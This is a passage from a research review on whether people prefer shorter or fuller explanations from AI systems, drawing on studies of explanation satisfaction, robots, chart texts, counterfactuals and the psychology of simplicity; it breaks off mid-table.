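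The researchers recruited 123 people online and kept 111 after removing those who gave nonsensical answers or finished too quickly or too slowly. Each participant played an analyst and saw six predictions about the weather or ships, each with a shorter and a longer explanation side by side. They rated both explanations from 1 to 7 on five statements adapted from the explanation satisfaction scale, covering understanding, detail, satisfaction, completeness and trustworthiness.

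There were nine types of comparison, each tested with two predictions. The table shows the average agreement that the explanation was satisfying, and how many of the five statements showed a significant difference between the two versions.

| What the longer version added | Satisfying: shorter version | Satisfying: longer version | Statements with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rules | 5.09 | 5.74 | 5 |
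| General rules | 4.90 | 6.23 | 5 |
| Background knowledge (rules removed from both) | 5.05 | 5.83 | 5 |
| Background knowledge (rules included in both) | 5.77 | 5.71 | 3 |
| General rules and background knowledge | 4.95 | 6.24 | 5 |
| General rules and repetition | 4.92 | 5.24 | 5 |
| Background knowledge and repetition | 4.94 | 5.82 | 5 |
| Repetition only | 5.57 | 5.14 | 2 |
| General rules in place of background knowledge | 5.00 | 5.82 | 3 |

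The longer version had the higher average on 42 of the 45 ratings (nine comparisons with five statements each). In six of the nine comparisons, it was rated significantly higher on all five statements, but Blom and colleagues counted any *p*-value below 0.1 as significant. At the more usual threshold of 0.05, only five comparisons qualify, because the one that added both rules and repetition falls short on satisfaction (*p* = 0.083). For the three comparisons outside the original six, Blom and colleagues report no significant difference across the five statements, although 8 of the 15 individual results fall below their own threshold.

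The general rules helped most consistently. Without the rule about blizzards, a reader has four weather forecasts and must work out why they matter. A participant who compared two explanations of a fog forecast called the one without a general rule "disjointed". Blom and colleagues conclude that people valued the rules because they made the explanation coherent, which fits the high correlation between coherence and quality in the forum answers.

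Participants rated the complete proof, which included repetition, slightly lower for satisfaction and trustworthiness than the version without it, and 65% said that the repetition added no helpful information. The complete proof still scored significantly higher for detail (5.89 against 5.51) and completeness (5.89 against 5.35). These were the only statements on the explanation satisfaction scale on which it gained, which shows the scale's tilt towards longer explanations.

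Background knowledge could be obvious to the reader or essential. For a heatwave prediction, the longer explanation added that 35 degrees is greater than 24 and 25 degrees. For a prediction about the location of a woman on a yacht, it added that she was alive and that the Celtic Sea was not. About 75% of the participants who compared these explanations found no helpful additional information in the longer ones. But the same filter, which selected facts by their type, also removed high humidity from an explanation of why a thunderstorm might set off asthma attacks, and one participant wrote that the humidity made the connection clear.

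The procedure may have favoured the longer explanations. After rating each pair, participants had to say whether the second explanation, which was always the longer one, contained helpful information missing from the first, so after the first pair they knew what to look for. A separate check with 35 people found that the order of the two explanations did not affect the preference.

Five people with a defence background also took part, but saw only the predictions about ships. They mostly rated the longer explanations a point or two higher and had similar complaints about repetition and trivial steps. One valued the rule defining illegal fishing, because a ship without the right permit can meet the definition by transferring its cargo to another vessel at sea, even if it catches no fish. Five people are too few for a statistical comparison, but their comments suggest that even readers with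 relevant experience wanted the rules.

### A robot's belief and its goal

Kopecka, Such and Luck (2024), in *The Role of Perception, Acceptance, and Cognition*, tested whether people want one reason for a robot's action or two. A household robot might prepare a meal because it believes it is almost a usual mealtime, or because its goal is to meet its user's needs. Many robots and software agents are built around such beliefs and goals, so they could report either or both.

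The researchers showed 468 people in the UK 28 actions by such a robot, each with one explanation. A quarter of the explanations gave a belief, a quarter a goal, a quarter both, and a quarter only restated the action. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how useful each explanation was for understanding what the robot did. Different groups saw different explanations for the same action, so the choice of actions did not favour any type. Each explanation appeared on its own page, which made direct comparison harder than in the study by Blom and colleagues.

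Each person's seven ratings for a type of explanation add up to a score between 7 and 49. The median score was 42 for combined explanations, 38 for beliefs, 36 for goals and 20 for restatements. Combined explanations scored significantly higher than each of the other types, as Kopecka and colleagues had predicted before collecting the data. For 64% of participants, combined explanations scored highest or tied for highest.

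The second reason raised ratings much less than the first. Dividing the medians by seven gives about 2.9 for a restatement, 5.1 for a goal, 5.4 for a belief and 6.0 for both. The first reason added more than two points on the seven-point scale, and the second added less than one. The inevitability account predicts diminishing returns like these, although a rating scale capped at 7 would tend to produce them too.

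Restatements are much like the placebic explanation in Mark's example, and their low score shows that participants did not accept just any answer to the question "Why did the robot do that?" But restatements were not matched in length to explanations that joined two reasons, so the study cannot show how much of the smaller gain came from the extra words.

People with a more positive attitude to the robot rated every type of explanation higher, including restatements. Those who felt more anxious about the robot rated explanations with reasons lower relative to restatements, and this difference was largest for the combined type. Kopecka and colleagues suggest that anxious people may want to engage less with the robot's reasoning.

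### Adding text to a chart

Many XAI methods produce charts instead of sentences. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, tested whether people feel they understand such charts better with a written explanation alongside. They used seven charts from earlier research, on subjects including credit risk, heart attacks and bicycle rentals. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model that can also process images, wrote the explanation for each.

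In one case, an AI system inspects a circuit board for faults, and the chart is a photograph of the board with coloured areas. The text explains that yellow marks the areas that most influenced the decision and points out a bright patch near a connector. It then compares the overlay to a pointer directing the inspector to one section of the board, and describes how an inspector could use it. The text thus explains how to read and use the chart, rather than giving further causes of the decision.

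The 128 participants rated all seven charts with the text and all seven without it, and about half saw the version with text first. On a scale from 1 to 5, average agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose by 0.35 with the text, from 3.61 to 3.96. Trust in the model's prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01, or by 0.26 before rounding. The gains were almost the same (0.38 and 0.28) among the 75 participants who passed all the attention and honesty checks. An earlier run with 63 other people and texts by an older model, GPT-4o, produced gains of 0.43 and 0.30.

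Perceived understanding rose for all seven charts. The gain was smallest (0.19) for a biography passage with the influential words highlighted, a format people already found easy. It was largest (0.53) for the circuit board, which was among the charts they found hardest without help. People who seldom used XAI tools also gained more. Text seems to have helped most when readers found the chart hard to understand on its own.

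The texts may also have increased trust by giving evidence that the tool works, without making the chart any clearer. Truss and colleagues had instructed the model to mention improvements in accuracy where the original research reported them, so the circuit-board text said that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. A statistical analysis linked nearly all of the gain in trust to the gain in perceived understanding, but both measures were participants' own ratings, and someone who felt reassured might have given higher ratings for both. Truss and colleagues accept that the texts may have created an illusion of understanding.

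It is also unclear how closely people read the texts. The circuit board text is about 200 words long, yet participants spent only about 5% longer on pages with a text, a difference that could be due to chance. They may have skimmed, or the text may have saved them time working out the chart.

### Ranges instead of single values

A counterfactual explanation can also become fuller by covering more cases. Suppose an AI system estimates the price of a house. A typical counterfactual describes one altered version of the house. It might say that the estimate would be €50,000 lower if the living area were 15 square metres smaller. An interval-based counterfactual gives a range for each feature within which the same result holds, such as a living area 12 to 18 square metres smaller. The reader learns more about how the system behaves, but the explanation doesn't add another cause.

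Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, compared the two formats in an online experiment with 236 people. They randomly assigned participants to receive single-value counterfactuals, intervals, scores for the importance of each feature, or no explanation. The study had three parts:

- In 20 trials, participants saw a house, the AI's estimate and any explanation, and then estimated the true price.
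- In another 20, they saw only the house and estimated both its true price and what the AI would predict.
- In the last 30, they chose whether to let the AI estimate the price or do it themselves.

In the first part, people who received intervals made significantly smaller errors than people who received no explanation. Those with single-value counterfactuals also made smaller errors on average, but this difference was not significant at the 5% level (*p* = 0.079). In the second part, the groups did not differ significantly. In the third, only the interval group chose the AI significantly more often than the group without explanations. That difference disappeared when three of the house's ten features were hidden.

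Röber and colleagues found no significant difference between the types of explanation, including between intervals and single values, although they describe intervals as clearly superior. One format can differ significantly from a control group while another narrowly fails to, even if the two are equally good. They also did not ask participants which format they preferred. People who let the AI make more of the estimates may have found the explanations reassuring, or they may have decided that the AI was better at the task. Across the groups, participants did tend to make larger errors when they relied on themselves. The study therefore gives only indirect support to the view that people want fuller explanations.

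### Which additions helped

The additions people valued contained information they would have had trouble supplying themselves. Few readers know the legal definition of illegal fishing or what a coloured patch on a circuit board means, but anyone can see that 35 is more than 25. The robot study offers a little more evidence for this. Kopecka and colleagues note that an observer can usually guess the goal behind an action more easily than the belief behind it, and beliefs scored significantly higher than goals in one of their two analyses but not the other.

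On this account, repetition and common-sense statements failed because readers already had the information. Longer causal chains may have failed to improve the forum answers for the same reason, if readers could fill in the intermediate steps. The preference for fuller explanations would then depend on how much an explanation adds to what its reader already knows, and a designer could not satisfy it just by including everything the system used. None of these researchers measured what each participant knew beforehand in enough detail to test this directly.

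People also mostly viewed shorter explanations favorably, though less so than fuller ones. In the study by Blom and colleagues, the shorter explanations usually averaged around 5 out of 7, so participants tended to agree that they were satisfying. Most people in the robot study found a single reason useful. The exception was the restatement, which gave no reason.

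## The view that people prefer shorter explanations

Many XAI designers assume that an explanation should be as short as possible. In many psychology experiments, people choosing between explanations of an event have tended to favour those with one cause over those with two. A few user studies of AI systems also support shorter explanations. But in most of this research, the shorter and longer explanations differed in more than length.

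### One disease or two

Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, asked whether people value simplicity for itself or only because simple explanations are more likely to be true. An earlier experiment by Read and Marcus-Newhall could not settle this. Participants read about Cheryl, who was tired, had gained weight and had an upset stomach, and rated pregnancy a better explanation than a combination of mononucleosis, a virus and a lack of exercise. But it is improbable that all three causes would occur at once, so participants may have preferred pregnancy only because it was more likely.

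Lombrozo invented diseases so that she could control how likely each one was. Students imagined being doctors to an alien with sore minttels and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome always causes both symptoms, Morad's disease always causes only sore minttels, and a Humel infection always causes only spots. When students knew nothing about how common the diseases were, 96% chose Tritchet's syndrome alone as the most satisfying explanation. Of these, 39% said that one disease was enough to account for both symptoms, and another 39% said that it was more likely.

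The second group had a point. By Bayes' rule,

P(one disease | symptoms) / P(two diseases | symptoms) = [P(symptoms | one) / P(symptoms | two)] × [P(one) / P(two)].

The first fraction on the right is 1 here, because both explanations guarantee the symptoms. Let *p* be the probability of having Tritchet's syndrome, and *q* and *r* the probabilities of having the other two diseases, which occur independently. The odds in favour of the single disease are then

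*p* / (*q* × *r*).

If 50 of Zorg's 750 aliens have each disease, *p* is 0.067 and *q* × *r* is 0.0044, so the single disease is 15 times as likely as the pair. The pair can still be more likely if both of its diseases are common. If 268 aliens have one and 280 have the other, *q* × *r* rises to 0.133, twice *p*.

In a second experiment, Lombrozo told 144 students how many aliens had each disease. She kept the single disease at 50 aliens and varied the numbers for the other two across eight groups of 18 students. The table shows five of the groups. The last column gives the share of students who would have chosen the single disease if choices had matched the probabilities.

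| Aliens with each of the other two diseases | Odds, one disease to two | Chose one disease | Share matching the probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 15:1 | 94% | 94% |
| 195 and 214 | 9:10 | 89% | 47% |
| 250 and 220 | 2:3 | 61% | 40% |
| 268 and 280 | 1:2 | 67% | 33% |
| 610 and 620 | 1:10 | 39% | 9% |

The students took the numbers into account but were biased toward the single disease. Lombrozo estimates that they behaved as if the odds in its favor were about four times what the figures implied, which amounts to giving it a 79% chance before looking at the figures. When the figures put the odds at 1:2, for example, multiplying by four gives 2:1, or 67%, which is the share of students who chose the single disease. The students would therefore be evenly split when the two diseases were roughly four times as likely as the one.

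The bias also affected what people remembered. In a third experiment, students watched screens of aliens testing positive or negative for each disease. When two diseases were twice as likely as one, students who still chose the single disease later estimated that 19% of aliens had it, while those who chose two diseases estimated 8%. The true figure was just under 7%.

In the last experiment, Lombrozo did the multiplication for one group of students, telling them that about 73 aliens had both of the diseases that cause one symptom each, while 50 had the disease that causes both symptoms. Only 17% of that group chose the single disease, compared with 61% at the same odds in the earlier experiment. People seem to use simplicity largely as a substitute for a probability they have not worked out.

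### Causes left unexplained and causes left out

People who prefer one disease to two as an explanation might prefer fewer causes, or they might prefer fewer unexplained causes. Pacer and Lombrozo separated these possibilities in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* (2017). In their version, an alien named Treda has her symptoms only if she has both Tritchet's and Morad's disease. Hummel's disease can cause both, but aliens can also develop them independently.

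One explanation was that Hummel's disease had caused Treda's other two diseases. This involves three causes, but only Hummel's is unexplained. The other explanation was that Treda did not have Hummel's disease and had developed the two diseases independently, which involves two causes, both unexplained. Participants chose the explanation with three causes 83% of the time.

Pacer and Lombrozo also tested a simple chain, in which Hummel's disease could cause only Tritchet's. Both explanations then left one cause unexplained, and 44% of people chose the one with more causes, so there was no clear preference. Only 36 people passed the reading checks in this experiment, but the pattern was the same in a second experiment with 291 people. Those people also saw how often the diseases occurred together.

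An explanation can therefore include another cause and still be simple in the way these participants cared about. Suppose the bank tells Mark that it would have lent him $65,000 because he has a fair credit score, and that his score is only fair because he once missed a payment. The second cause explains the first, so the number of unexplained causes is still one. Adding an independent cause, such as his income, would raise the number to two. But people do not always object to that either. Zemla and colleagues found that forum answers with more unexplained causes got higher ratings.

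Vrantsidis and Lombrozo, in *Inside Ockham's Razor*, examined what people make of the causes that an explanation leaves out. An antique clock runs slow and skips hours. Misplaced spring-plugs would cause both faults, whereas worn gears would only make it run slow and a winding malfunction would only make it skip hours. Someone who blames the spring-plugs might be leaving open whether the gears are also worn, or might mean that they are not. The comparison between one cause and two depends on which is meant:

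- If the explanations leave other causes open, it is *p* against *q* × *r*.
- If they rule other causes out, it is *p* × (1 − *q*) × (1 − *r*) against *q* × *r* × (1 − *p*).

When each defect occurs in 20% of clocks, a single cause is more likely than two, by 5 to 1 if the clock may also have other defects and by 4 to 1 if it has no others. When each occurs in 80% of clocks, the single cause is still more likely if other defects are allowed, by 0.8 to 0.64. If they are ruled out, two causes are more likely, by 0.128 to 0.032, because a clock is unlikely to be free of two such common defects.

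In three studies with 982 people, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo used explanations that explicitly ruled out the other causes. Participants still tended to ignore the absent causes, which biased them towards explanations with one cause even when explanations with two were more probable. The bias shrank when the effects could not occur without the absence, or when the researchers described the absence as a cause with its own effects.

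If bank customers read explanations in the same way, they may accept a bare one without considering what it omits. A high rating could then mean that they hadn't noticed a missing cause, though they might have welcomed being told about it.

### Doing more with less

Sehl, Friedman and Denison explain the preference differently in *Doing things efficiently* (2024), which reports seven experiments with 2,820 people. They argue that people like simple explanations, as they like simple methods, because both achieve a goal with less.

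Rost's *Brain Lessons*, a blog post for trial lawyers, quotes some of the study's materials. In them, Gozo flies turn purple if they eat two minerals, alion and balion, or if they eat a single mineral, calion. Some participants chose the more appealing explanation of why a fly was purple, and others chose the more appealing way to turn one purple. When they had no information about how reliable the minerals were, both groups preferred the single mineral.

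According to the press text in Neuroscience News' *Why We're Wired to Love Simple Solutions*, participants consistently favoured the simpler options. But according to the paper's abstract, printed beneath it, this preference often diminished and reversed once participants had statistics on how reliable or widespread the causes were. In one task, a molecule called cancon makes rocks purple and rough 65% of the time. Ancon makes them purple 90% of the time, and bancon makes them rough 90% of the time. If ancon and bancon act independently, together they produce both changes 81% of the time. Rost reports that people given figures like these were more likely to choose the pair, both as an explanation and as a method.

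Unlike the probability account, the efficiency account could apply to explanations that everyone knows to be true, since naming one true cause takes less effort than naming two. But it also implies that people will accept another cause when it makes the explanation serve its purpose better, because naming fewer causes is more efficient only if the explanation still serves that purpose equally well.

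People also seem to rely on simplicity to judge explanations accurately, not just to save themselves thought. *Simplicity is Used to Promote Accuracy (vs. Efficiency) in Explanation Evaluations* describes two studies with 766 people, who relied on simplicity more when their goal was accuracy than when it was efficiency. Their judgements were slower and more accurate when they relied more on simplicity. This fits Lombrozo's view that simplicity helps people estimate probabilities. It does not contradict Sehl and colleagues, who use "efficiency" to mean efficiency in achieving an outcome, not speed of judgement.

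### Longer rules take longer to use

XAI researchers drew on this psychology early. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) cited Lombrozo's finding but pointed out that designers needed experiments to learn how long an explanation should be. They ran several, using sets of rules like those a machine-learning system might produce. The rules determined which foods or medicines would suit an alien, given conditions such as rainy weather or the alien's grumpiness.

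Lage and colleagues tested the effect of explanation size by varying the number of rules (2, 5 or 10) and the number of terms in each rule's output (2 or 5). They recruited 300 people and kept 128, excluding the rest mainly for failing practice questions. Participants used the rules to predict a recommendation, check one, or work out whether changing a condition would change the recommendation.

Each additional rule added about a second to the time people took, and each additional term about two seconds. After a correction for the number of tests, the effect on time was significant in only one of the two settings (food or medicine), but the paper names one setting in its text and the other in its table. The size of the explanation had no clear effect on accuracy.

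Participants also rated longer explanations significantly less satisfying in both settings. A set of ten rules scored about 0.4 points worse than a set of two on a five-point scale. An earlier version of the research, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems* (2018), reported that more complex explanations slowed responses and lowered satisfaction but had little effect on accuracy.

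These experiments measured "satisfaction" on a scale from "very easy to use" to "very hard to use". This is a measure of effort, and an explanation can be worth some effort. Lage and colleagues add that faster workers effectively earned more per hour, which may have made anything slow unpopular. The additional rules were also mostly irrelevant to the question. A participant had to find the rule that applied to one alien, and eight more rules about other conditions made that search longer without giving further causes of the recommendation.

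Another result from the same research suggests that a compact explanation can be harder to use if readers have to look up its terms. Participants answered faster when the rules spelled out a combination of conditions wherever it was needed than when they defined it once and then referred to it by name. The difference was about 8 seconds for food and 13 for medicine.

### Two reasons or four for a meeting time

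Rachmut, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems*, asked people to choose between shorter and longer explanations. They study systems in which software agents, each representing a person, agree on a joint plan such as a meeting schedule. A user can ask why the system chose one plan over another.

In their user study, participants imagined having to attend two meetings with Bob. Charlie would join only the first and David only the second. Everyone had rated each time slot from 1 (strongly positive) to 7 (strongly negative), and the system looked for the schedule with the lowest total. It put the first meeting in the afternoon and the second in the evening, for a total of 10. Participants then considered why the meetings could not be earlier, at noon and in the afternoon.

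An explanation counts as valid in this framework if the ratings it cites for the alternative add up to at least the total for the chosen plan. To find the shortest one, the software sorts the ratings from worst to best and adds them up until they reach that total. The study used three versions:

| Version | Ratings cited for the earlier times | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Two reasons | First meeting: you 4, Bob 7 | 11 |
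| Three reasons | First meeting: you 4, Charlie 3. Second meeting: Bob 4 | 11 |
| Four reasons | First meeting: you 4, Charlie 3. Second meeting: you 2, David 2 | 11 |

Of the 64 people who compared two reasons with three, 64.1% found the two-reason version easier to understand, and the same percentage would choose it to give to someone else. Of the 63 who compared two reasons with four, 81.0% found the two-reason version easier to understand, and 77.8% would choose it to give to someone else. Rachmut and colleagues conclude that users strongly prefer concise explanations, and that this preference grows with the difference in length.

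A total of at least 11 is worse than 10, so the short version already justified the schedule without a third or fourth reason. But the longer versions replaced Bob's strong objection to noon with milder ratings that gave the same total, so they were not simply the short version with more reasons added.

On this scale 4 is neutral, so nobody in the longer versions dislikes the earlier times. The four-reason version lists two people's "moderately positive" ratings of the afternoon slot among the reasons against it. Participants may have preferred the short version because it identified the real obstacle. The software starts with the worst ratings, which produces both the shortest explanation and the strongest reasons, so the effect of length is hard to separate from the effect of stronger reasons. A better test of length would have kept Bob's 7 and added Charlie's 3.

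The questions also favored the shorter version. Two numbers are easier to add than four, so people were likely to find the shorter sum easier to understand. Rachmut and colleagues did not ask which explanation was more complete or more convincing. The printed questionnaire showed the short version first, which may also have helped it a little.

### The argument from selection

Another argument for short explanations is that people mention only a few of an event's many causes when they explain it to one another, so an AI system should arguably do the same. Someone explaining a house fire will mention the dropped cigarette but not the oxygen in the air. Jern, Derrow-Pinion and Piergiovanni give the example of a reckless driver, who might be late for a meeting, not know the speed limit or have a broken speedometer. Any one of these could account for the speeding, and a passenger who offered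 all three would seem to be over-explaining.

This argument gives researchers in formal XAI, who define explanations mathematically, a reason to look for minimal ones. Rachmut and colleagues compare their shortest explanations to minimal unsatisfiable sets, which explain why a problem has no solution. The requirements in such a set cannot all be met together, but dropping any one of them makes it possible to meet the rest. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* lists properties that researchers have proposed for counterfactuals, including minimality, which requires the change to the input to be as small as possible.

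An example from that paper can be used to test the argument. A system decides where to take a friend:

- On hot days it chooses the beach.
- On mild days it chooses the mountain if the friend likes climbing.
- On freezing days it chooses the mountain if the friend likes skiing.
- Otherwise it chooses the cinema.

If the day is hot and the friend likes climbing, the paper's definition of a necessary reason allows two explanations for choosing the beach: the heat alone, or the heat together with the friend's hobby. The heat alone is the minimal explanation, and it is better because the hobby made no difference.

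Now suppose the day is mild, so the system chooses the mountain. The definition again allows two minimal explanations, the mild weather or the love of climbing. Both are correct, because changing either one alone would have changed the decision. But neither is enough by itself to explain the choice. On the same mild day, the system would take a friend who likes reading to the cinema, so a reader who learns only about the weather is missing half of what produced the decision.

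The argument from selection supports leaving out the hobby on the hot day, but not on the mild day, when it mattered. People who select causes are not necessarily looking for the fewest. In *The Preference for Joint Attributions Over Contrast-Factor Attributions in Causal Contrast Situations*, participants preferred jointly sufficient causes over a single distinguishing factor. The paper compares this to classical mechanics, in which a body's motion depends on the combined effect of all the forces acting on it.

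A defender of short explanations can answer that customers rarely need to hear all the causes that together were sufficient for a decision. A bank's model may use dozens of features, and listing them all would make it hard for Mark to find the one he wants to know about. This is a good argument against listing everything, but it doesn't settle whether Mark should hear one cause or two, because "you have a fair credit score" is also a selection from those features.

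### Possible causes and known causes

Konuk and colleagues distinguish working out what the causes are from choosing which known causes to mention. Lombrozo's students were working out which diseases Treda had, whereas a bank explaining its own decision already knows the causes. If the causes are known to be present, *p*, *q* and *r* are all 1, so *p* / (*q* × *r*) is also 1 and there is no Bayesian reason to prefer the single cause.

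The options also differ. Lombrozo notes that her students chose between A and a combination of two other causes, B and C, which differs from choosing between A and "A and B". Mark's bank faces the second kind of choice if it is deciding whether to add his income to an explanation that already mentions his credit score. The income would not be an alternative to the score, because both contributed to the decision.

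Some evidence suggests that the preference weakens when the shorter and longer explanations are equally probable. In an experiment by Lagnado, which Lombrozo describes, people who learned that one disease was as probable as a pair of diseases found the two explanations equally good. But the participants were only 20 computer science graduate students, and each saw the problem with several different probabilities, which probably drew their attention to the numbers.

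*Simplicity as a Cue to Probability* (Vrantsidis and Lombrozo, 2022) provides the best evidence on the other side. The 233 participants rated one-disease and two-disease explanations from 0 to 100, either for probability or for how satisfying they were. The one-disease explanations scored about 36 points higher. Participants also thought the single disease was more common and, contrary to an earlier finding by Johnson and colleagues, more likely to produce the symptoms. After Vrantsidis and Lombrozo controlled for both beliefs, the one-disease explanations still scored about 27 points higher for both satisfaction and probability.

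In a second study, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo gave participants the relevant probabilities, which made it easier to work out how likely each explanation was. Simplicity still raised the ratings, and its effect on how satisfying an explanation seemed was about as large as before. People therefore appear to like simple explanations for some reason besides their likelihood. They suggest that simple explanations may be easier to process, remember or pass on, and any of these advantages could also apply to an explanation known to be true.

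Even so, the two-disease explanation in these studies was a rival diagnosis, not a fuller account of the same one. The use of invented diseases may also have affected the results. *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Symptom Checker* notes that people in laboratory studies tend to prefer simple explanations, while experiments in natural settings have found that complexity makes explanations more satisfying. It advises caution about results from alien illnesses, which researchers use to keep prior knowledge out of the experiment. Someone who knows nothing about minttels has little basis for wondering how a disease makes minttels sore.

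Defenders of brevity could also argue that an AI system's explanation may be false. Many XAI methods only approximate what a model does, so a cautious reader might reasonably trust "A" more than "A and B". But that reasoning would count against any addition, however useful, and the safest explanation would give no cause at all. The restatements in the robot study by Kopecka and colleagues came close to giving no cause, and participants rated them far below the other explanations.

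## The view that the right amount depends on the event, the person and the setting

The forum readers studied by Zemla and colleagues liked answers with more causes, while the students in Lombrozo's study preferred explanations that cited one disease to those that cited two. Both findings make sense if people want different amounts of explanation for different things. Psychologists and philosophers have proposed three accounts of what makes the difference: the complexity of the event, whether people are judging how likely the causes are or how well they fit the evidence, and what the listener will do with the answer. Researchers who study AI systems have also looked at the reader's personality and expertise, the time available, and whether people read the explanation or hear it.

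### Complex explanations for complex events

In *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching*, Lim and Oppenheimer propose that an explanation satisfies people most when it is about as complex as the event it explains. They noticed that the questions used by Zemla and colleagues were more complicated than Lombrozo's alien diseases. When they had new participants rate the complexity of those questions, the questions rated more complex tended to be those the original participants thought needed more complex answers.

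They then ran four experiments. In the first, 286 people read short stories about a thriving company, a university having a great year, a struggling baseball team and an employee failing at his job. Each story contained either one detail or three. For example, the short university story mentions only a national top-twenty ranking, and the long one adds the graduates' good prospects and the new students' high grades. People thought a satisfying explanation would need a complexity of 5.59 for stories with three details and 4.95 for stories with one, on a scale from 1 to 9.

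In the second experiment, 201 people wrote explanations themselves. Raters who did not know which version each writer had seen judged explanations of the longer stories to be more complex (4.53 out of 10, against 4.04 for the shorter ones). Those explanations were also longer (about 31 words against 26) but contained almost the same number of causes (1.29 against 1.26), so the writers mostly said more about a cause instead of adding another.

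In the third experiment, 523 people rated their satisfaction with explanations written in the second. Each extra point of complexity raised satisfaction by 0.52 points on a nine-point scale when the story described a complex event, with three details, and by 0.24 points when it described a simple one, with one detail.

That is weaker support than the word "matching" suggests. Even when the event was simple, people preferred a complex explanation to a simple one, though a desire for a match should have put them off it. Lim and Oppenheimer accept that participants generally liked complexity as well as preferring a match. The complex explanations may also have been better in other ways. The raters' complexity scores correlated with word count at 0.87, so the "simple" explanations were largely the short ones, and some of their writers may have made less effort.

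The fourth experiment controlled for story length, because a long story might itself lead people to expect a long explanation. All 253 participants read stories with two details, which were both good, both bad or one of each. They thought the mixed stories needed more complex explanations than the others (5.67 against 5.15). By the same reasoning, a bank customer with a high income and several missed payments should want a fuller explanation than one whose record is uniformly poor. But this experiment measured only what people expected to need, and none of the four experiments involved a decision by an AI system.

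### Likely causes and well-fitting causes

Bayes' rule combines how likely the causes were beforehand with how well they account for what happened, but people can seldom calculate either. In *Simplicity and complexity preferences in causal explanation*, Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019) argue that people instead treat simplicity as a sign that the causes were likely, and complexity as a sign that they fit the evidence. These rules of thumb are "opponent heuristics" because one leads people toward simpler explanations and the other toward more complex ones.

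With Lombrozo's diseases, which never failed to produce their symptoms, complexity had no advantage to signal. Suppose instead that the single disease produces both symptoms only 50% of the time, while the other two diseases together do so 90% of the time. If the single disease starts out 2.5 times as likely as the pair, the odds in its favour fall to

2.5 × (0.5 / 0.9) ≈ 1.4.

If people sense this without doing the arithmetic, they should care less about simplicity when causes are unreliable, and Johnson and colleagues found that they do. The first of their five studies gave direct evidence that people use both rules. In the second and third, people preferred simple explanations more strongly when causes always had their effects than when they had them only sometimes. In the fourth and fifth, the preference was stronger for physical systems than for social ones, which suggests that people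 expect human affairs to be less predictable.

*Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* offers similar evidence. When the researchers told participants how common and how reliable the causes were, with equal figures for both explanations, the preference for simplicity weakened. Where people had preferred complexity, that preference sometimes reversed. Both changes make sense if people use simplicity and complexity as substitutes for information they lack.

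If Mark trusts the bank to know why its model approved his loan, he does not need simplicity as a sign that the cause is real. He may still wonder whether a fair credit score is enough to explain the decision, so the rule that favours complexity could still apply. People would then lean towards elaborated explanations whenever the causes are not in doubt. It is less clear whether Mark would think of a lending model as a physical system that follows fixed rules or as part of the less predictable social world, and the account has different implications for the two.

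### What the listener will do with the answer

Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, start from the fact that an explanation is something one person tells another. They model a speaker who knows the causes and chooses among possible messages. The probability of choosing message *m* is

P(*m*) ∝ exp(β × [*U*(*m*) − Cost(*m*)]).

*U*(*m*) is how well the listener is expected to do in a decision after hearing the message. Cost(*m*) is the effort of producing and understanding the message, which may depend on its length or obscurity. β measures how reliably the speaker picks the best message, and when it is large, she almost always does. An additional cause belongs in the explanation if the expected improvement in the listener's decision outweighs the extra effort of producing and understanding it.

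In their example of a case where a longer explanation is better, Bob comes home to find that someone has stolen some of his milk. He knows that Charlie, Dana or both drank it, and he wants to confront whoever did. He asks Alice, who knows that they both did. The table shows how well each of Bob's options would turn out.

| Bob confronts | Only Charlie took it | Only Dana took it | Both took it |
|---|---|---|---|
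| Charlie | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Dana | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose Alice names only Charlie, and Bob takes her literally, so he still does not know whether Dana is guilty. If he thinks her guilt and innocence equally likely, confronting Charlie alone and confronting both have the same expected value of 0.5, so he might do either. Since Charlie and Dana both took the milk, he will score 1 if he confronts both and 0 if he confronts only Charlie, which averages 0.5. If Alice names both, he will confront both and score 1. Naming Dana adds 0.5 to his average score, so Alice should name her unless the drawbacks of doing so outweigh that gain.

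A second true cause can also be worthless to the listener. In another of their examples, a thatched house burned down during a drought, and both the thatch and the drought were necessary for the fire. Bob asks why it happened because he is wondering whether to replace his own thatched roof. He needs to know that thatch was a cause, but also hearing about the drought would not change what he does. How much a listener needs to hear also depends on what they already believe. If Bob knows that Dana usually takes his food and Charlie rarely does, hearing Charlie's name tells him most of what he needs, because he already suspects Dana.

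If Mark only wants to know whether to ask for more, it may be enough to tell him that he could have borrowed $65,000. The credit score becomes useful if he wants to keep his access to large loans or to advise Mary. The model can therefore justify including one cause and leaving out another that is equally true, which a general preference for brevity or detail cannot do.

Harding and colleagues support the model with existing experiments on which causes people choose to mention, but they do not test how much explanation people want. They also choose the pay-offs in their examples, and anyone who can set the pay-offs after seeing a result could make the formula fit it. A fair test would fix the listener's decision in advance. For example, half the participants could be deciding whether to borrow more and half whether to dispute their credit score, and all of them would be offered the same two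 explanations.

The model's more sophisticated listener also learns from what the speaker leaves out. If Bob is late to meet Charlie, and Alice says Charlie is cross "because you were late", Bob can infer that forgetting Charlie's birthday was not part of the reason. Real listeners may make such inferences less often, since Vrantsidis and Lombrozo's participants readily ignored absent causes.

### A best number of reasons

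If benefits shrink with each addition while costs keep growing, ratings should rise with complexity and then fall. Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues, in *An Empirical Investigation of Users' Assessment of XAI Explanations*, reported such a peak in 2024. They showed 280 people explanations of a credit-risk model's decisions. Each person saw one of three types:

- a plain explanation naming the features that mattered most
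- a counterfactual
- a "complex counterfactual", which combined an "even if" clause with another altered feature

The explanations mentioned up to three features. The table shows how many people said that they were understandable and sufficiently detailed.

| Features mentioned | Understandable | Sufficient detail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 75% | about 35% |
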